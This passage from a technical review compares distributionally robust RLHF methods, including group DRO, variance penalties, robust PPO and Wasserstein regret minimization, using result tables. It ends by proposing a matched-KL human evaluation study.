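Zheng and colleagues used an ordinary reward model and made only the policy stage robust. Their method infers two groups of responses, penalizes the variance between the groups' average returns, and relaxes the KL penalty on responses from the weaker group. The relaxed penalty is meant to help the policy improve on difficult material. But if the scores are low because the reward model is inaccurate on that material, the relaxed penalty also gives the policy more freedom to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

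They trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows each method's win rate minus its loss rate against PPO with a fixed KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4. The Just Train Twice row is for an adapted version of that method, which adds a small multiple of the worst group's return to the average return. Both this version and group DRO used the inferred groups.

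| Method | Harmful prompts | Helpful prompts | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | +14.5 | +22.8 | +16.4 |
| Variance penalty only | +6.7 | +15.4 | +8.4 |
| Adaptive KL penalty only | +1.0 | +3.9 | +4.9 |
| Just Train Twice | +12.0 | +12.8 | +4.7 |
| Group DRO | +9.3 | +7.3 | +3.1 |

Human judges largely agreed with GPT-4, giving the full method margins of 12.9, 17.7 and 16.9 points. Group DRO also beat PPO on all three tasks, though by less. Zheng and colleagues don't make clear whether group DRO and Just Train Twice used the adaptive KL penalty. If neither did, the fairer comparison is with the variance penalty alone, which both beat on harmful prompts. Zheng and colleagues didn't compare any of the methods directly with each other.

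The variance penalty also needs to be small. With a coefficient of 1 instead of 0.01, the method lost more comparisons than it won on summaries and harmful prompts, possibly because a policy can reduce the variance by doing worse on the easier group. In the paper's training curves, the penalty narrows the reward gap between the easier and harder groups. But those rewards come from the reward model, and Zheng and colleagues don't split their win rates by group, so it is unclear whether judges would see an improvement in the harder group.

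### Making both stages robust

Mandal and colleagues combined their robust reward models with a robust version of PPO, which gives more weight to the prompts in each batch whose reward is lowest after the KL penalty. They trained on 5,000 prompts and used the same radius at both stages. On HHH Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, accuracy was 66.2% with ordinary training and 69.0% at the radius that scored highest, 0.6.

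The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 216 comparisons. If that is the size, the best run got six more right than the baseline, and the standard error of each score is about 3 points. Ordinary DPO also reached 69.0%, although it trained on 400,000 pairs.

On RewardBench, the policy's average rose from 48.7% to 52.3% at a radius of 0.1. As with the reward models, math improved most, from 14.1% to 38.3%, while mean accuracy on the six code subsets fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. The researchers counted an item as correct if the policy gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, so this test doesn't assess the text the policy generates.

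Since both stages changed together, these results can't show whether the robust reward model helped. Separating the effects would require two more policies, one trained with a robust reward model and ordinary PPO, and one trained with an ordinary reward model and robust PPO.

Robust PPO also compares scores across prompts, although Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. In the earlier example, the two extra points for every cooking response didn't affect the rankings, but they would lead robust PPO to give cooking prompts less weight. Such offsets can also distort the average returns that Zheng and colleagues compare.

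This is less of a problem when a program can check the answers, because success means the same thing on every prompt. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, group DRO at the policy stage raised the worst group's first-attempt solve rate on math problems from 33.9% to 39.6%. A worst-group policy objective can therefore work when the reward is reliable, but this result doesn't show whether it works with learned rewards.

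### Minimizing regret instead of maximizing the worst value

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the learned reward itself as uncertain. Their Wasserstein set contains the reward distributions close to the learned reward. For each prompt, this reduces to the set of average score vectors $s$ whose total absolute difference from the learned scores is at most $\delta$. Standard DRO would choose the policy with the highest value under the worst such scores. They instead minimize the largest regret:

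$$\min_\pi \; \max_s \; \Big[\max_i s_i - \sum_i \pi_i s_i\Big]$$

The first term inside the brackets is the score of the best response if $s$ is correct, and the second is the policy's expected score. A constant added to all the scores for a prompt cancels out.

Suppose two responses have learned scores of 2 and 1.5, and $\delta$ is 1.

| Probability of each response | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
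|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 75% / 25% | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| 50% / 50% | 1.25 | 0.75 |

DRO ignores the learned ranking and picks the even split, because the worst case lowers the score of whichever response the policy uses most. Minimizing regret gives a 75/25 split, which hedges but still favors the response with the higher score. The paper proves that if the learned ranking is correct, the regret method achieves at least as much true reward as DRO. The guarantee does not apply in a group where the reward model ranks responses wrongly, and favoring the higher score there can reduce true reward.

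In practice, the algorithm adds a bonus to the reward in group relative policy optimization (the unrelated "GRPO" mentioned earlier). The bonus depends on a response's score and current probability, and $\delta$ grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

The experiments used a policy with half a billion parameters and a separate, larger reward model to stand in for true quality. The table shows each method's highest "true" reward, measured as the improvement over the initial policy and averaged over five seeds, along with the training reward and KL distance at that point.

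| Method | Peak "true" reward | Training reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret method | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| Group relative policy optimization | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

The regret method gained 0.64 more than DRO at nearly the same KL distance. It had a lower training reward than group relative policy optimization but a higher "true" reward, as expected if it reduced over-optimization. But the researchers also used the evaluating model to set the initial $\delta$ and tune other settings, which may have favored their method.

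The study has no groups, and its target is the population's average reward. A policy could have zero regret by that standard and still serve a minority badly. Chidambaram and colleagues address this in their policy for users of unknown type by measuring regret separately for each type.

### A test at matched KL distance

A direct test would compare policies trained on an average-loss reward model and a group DRO reward model:

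1. Train both reward models on the same pairs, with the same base model, tuning budget and number of seeds.
2. Optimize a policy against each, using the same ordinary PPO algorithm and several values of $\beta$.
3. Select policies at matched KL distances, including some far from the reference model. Matching $\beta$ isn't enough, because the two reward models may have scores of different sizes. Also record the KL distance within each group, since equal averages can hide different shifts.
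4. Generate responses to new prompts and collect fresh human labels, with the two policies' responses in random order. For annotator groups, the judges should come from the group in question.
5. Report each group's win rate at each distance, and compare both policies with the reference model to see whether the worst group gained in absolute terms.

Evaluators need to define bias groups differently in step 4, because a new response has no chosen or rejected label. For length bias, they could use prompts for which a short answer is clearly best.

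Detecting a 55% win rate against an even split with the usual 80% power takes about 785 comparisons, not counting ties. Testing eight groups at three distances would take almost 19,000. A smaller study could test only the two or three groups that were weakest under average-loss training.

Nobody appears to have published this test. The table shows how the closest studies differ from it.

| Study | Robust stage | Results by group | Judge of the policies | Matched KL |
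|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Policy, with separate rewards | Yes | GPT-4 | Not reported |
| Zheng and colleagues | Policy | Rewards only, not win rates | People and GPT-4 | Rewards plotted against KL |
| Mandal and colleagues | Reward model and policy | No | Existing benchmark labels | Not reported |
| Wang, Liu and Blanchet | Policy | No | A second reward model | Rewards plotted against KL |

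If the group DRO policy wins in the weakest group at small KL distances but loses its lead at larger ones, the likely cause is an error that rarely appeared in the training pairs. Annotators could then label pairs of responses from the distance where the lead disappears, and developers could add them to the next round of reward model training.
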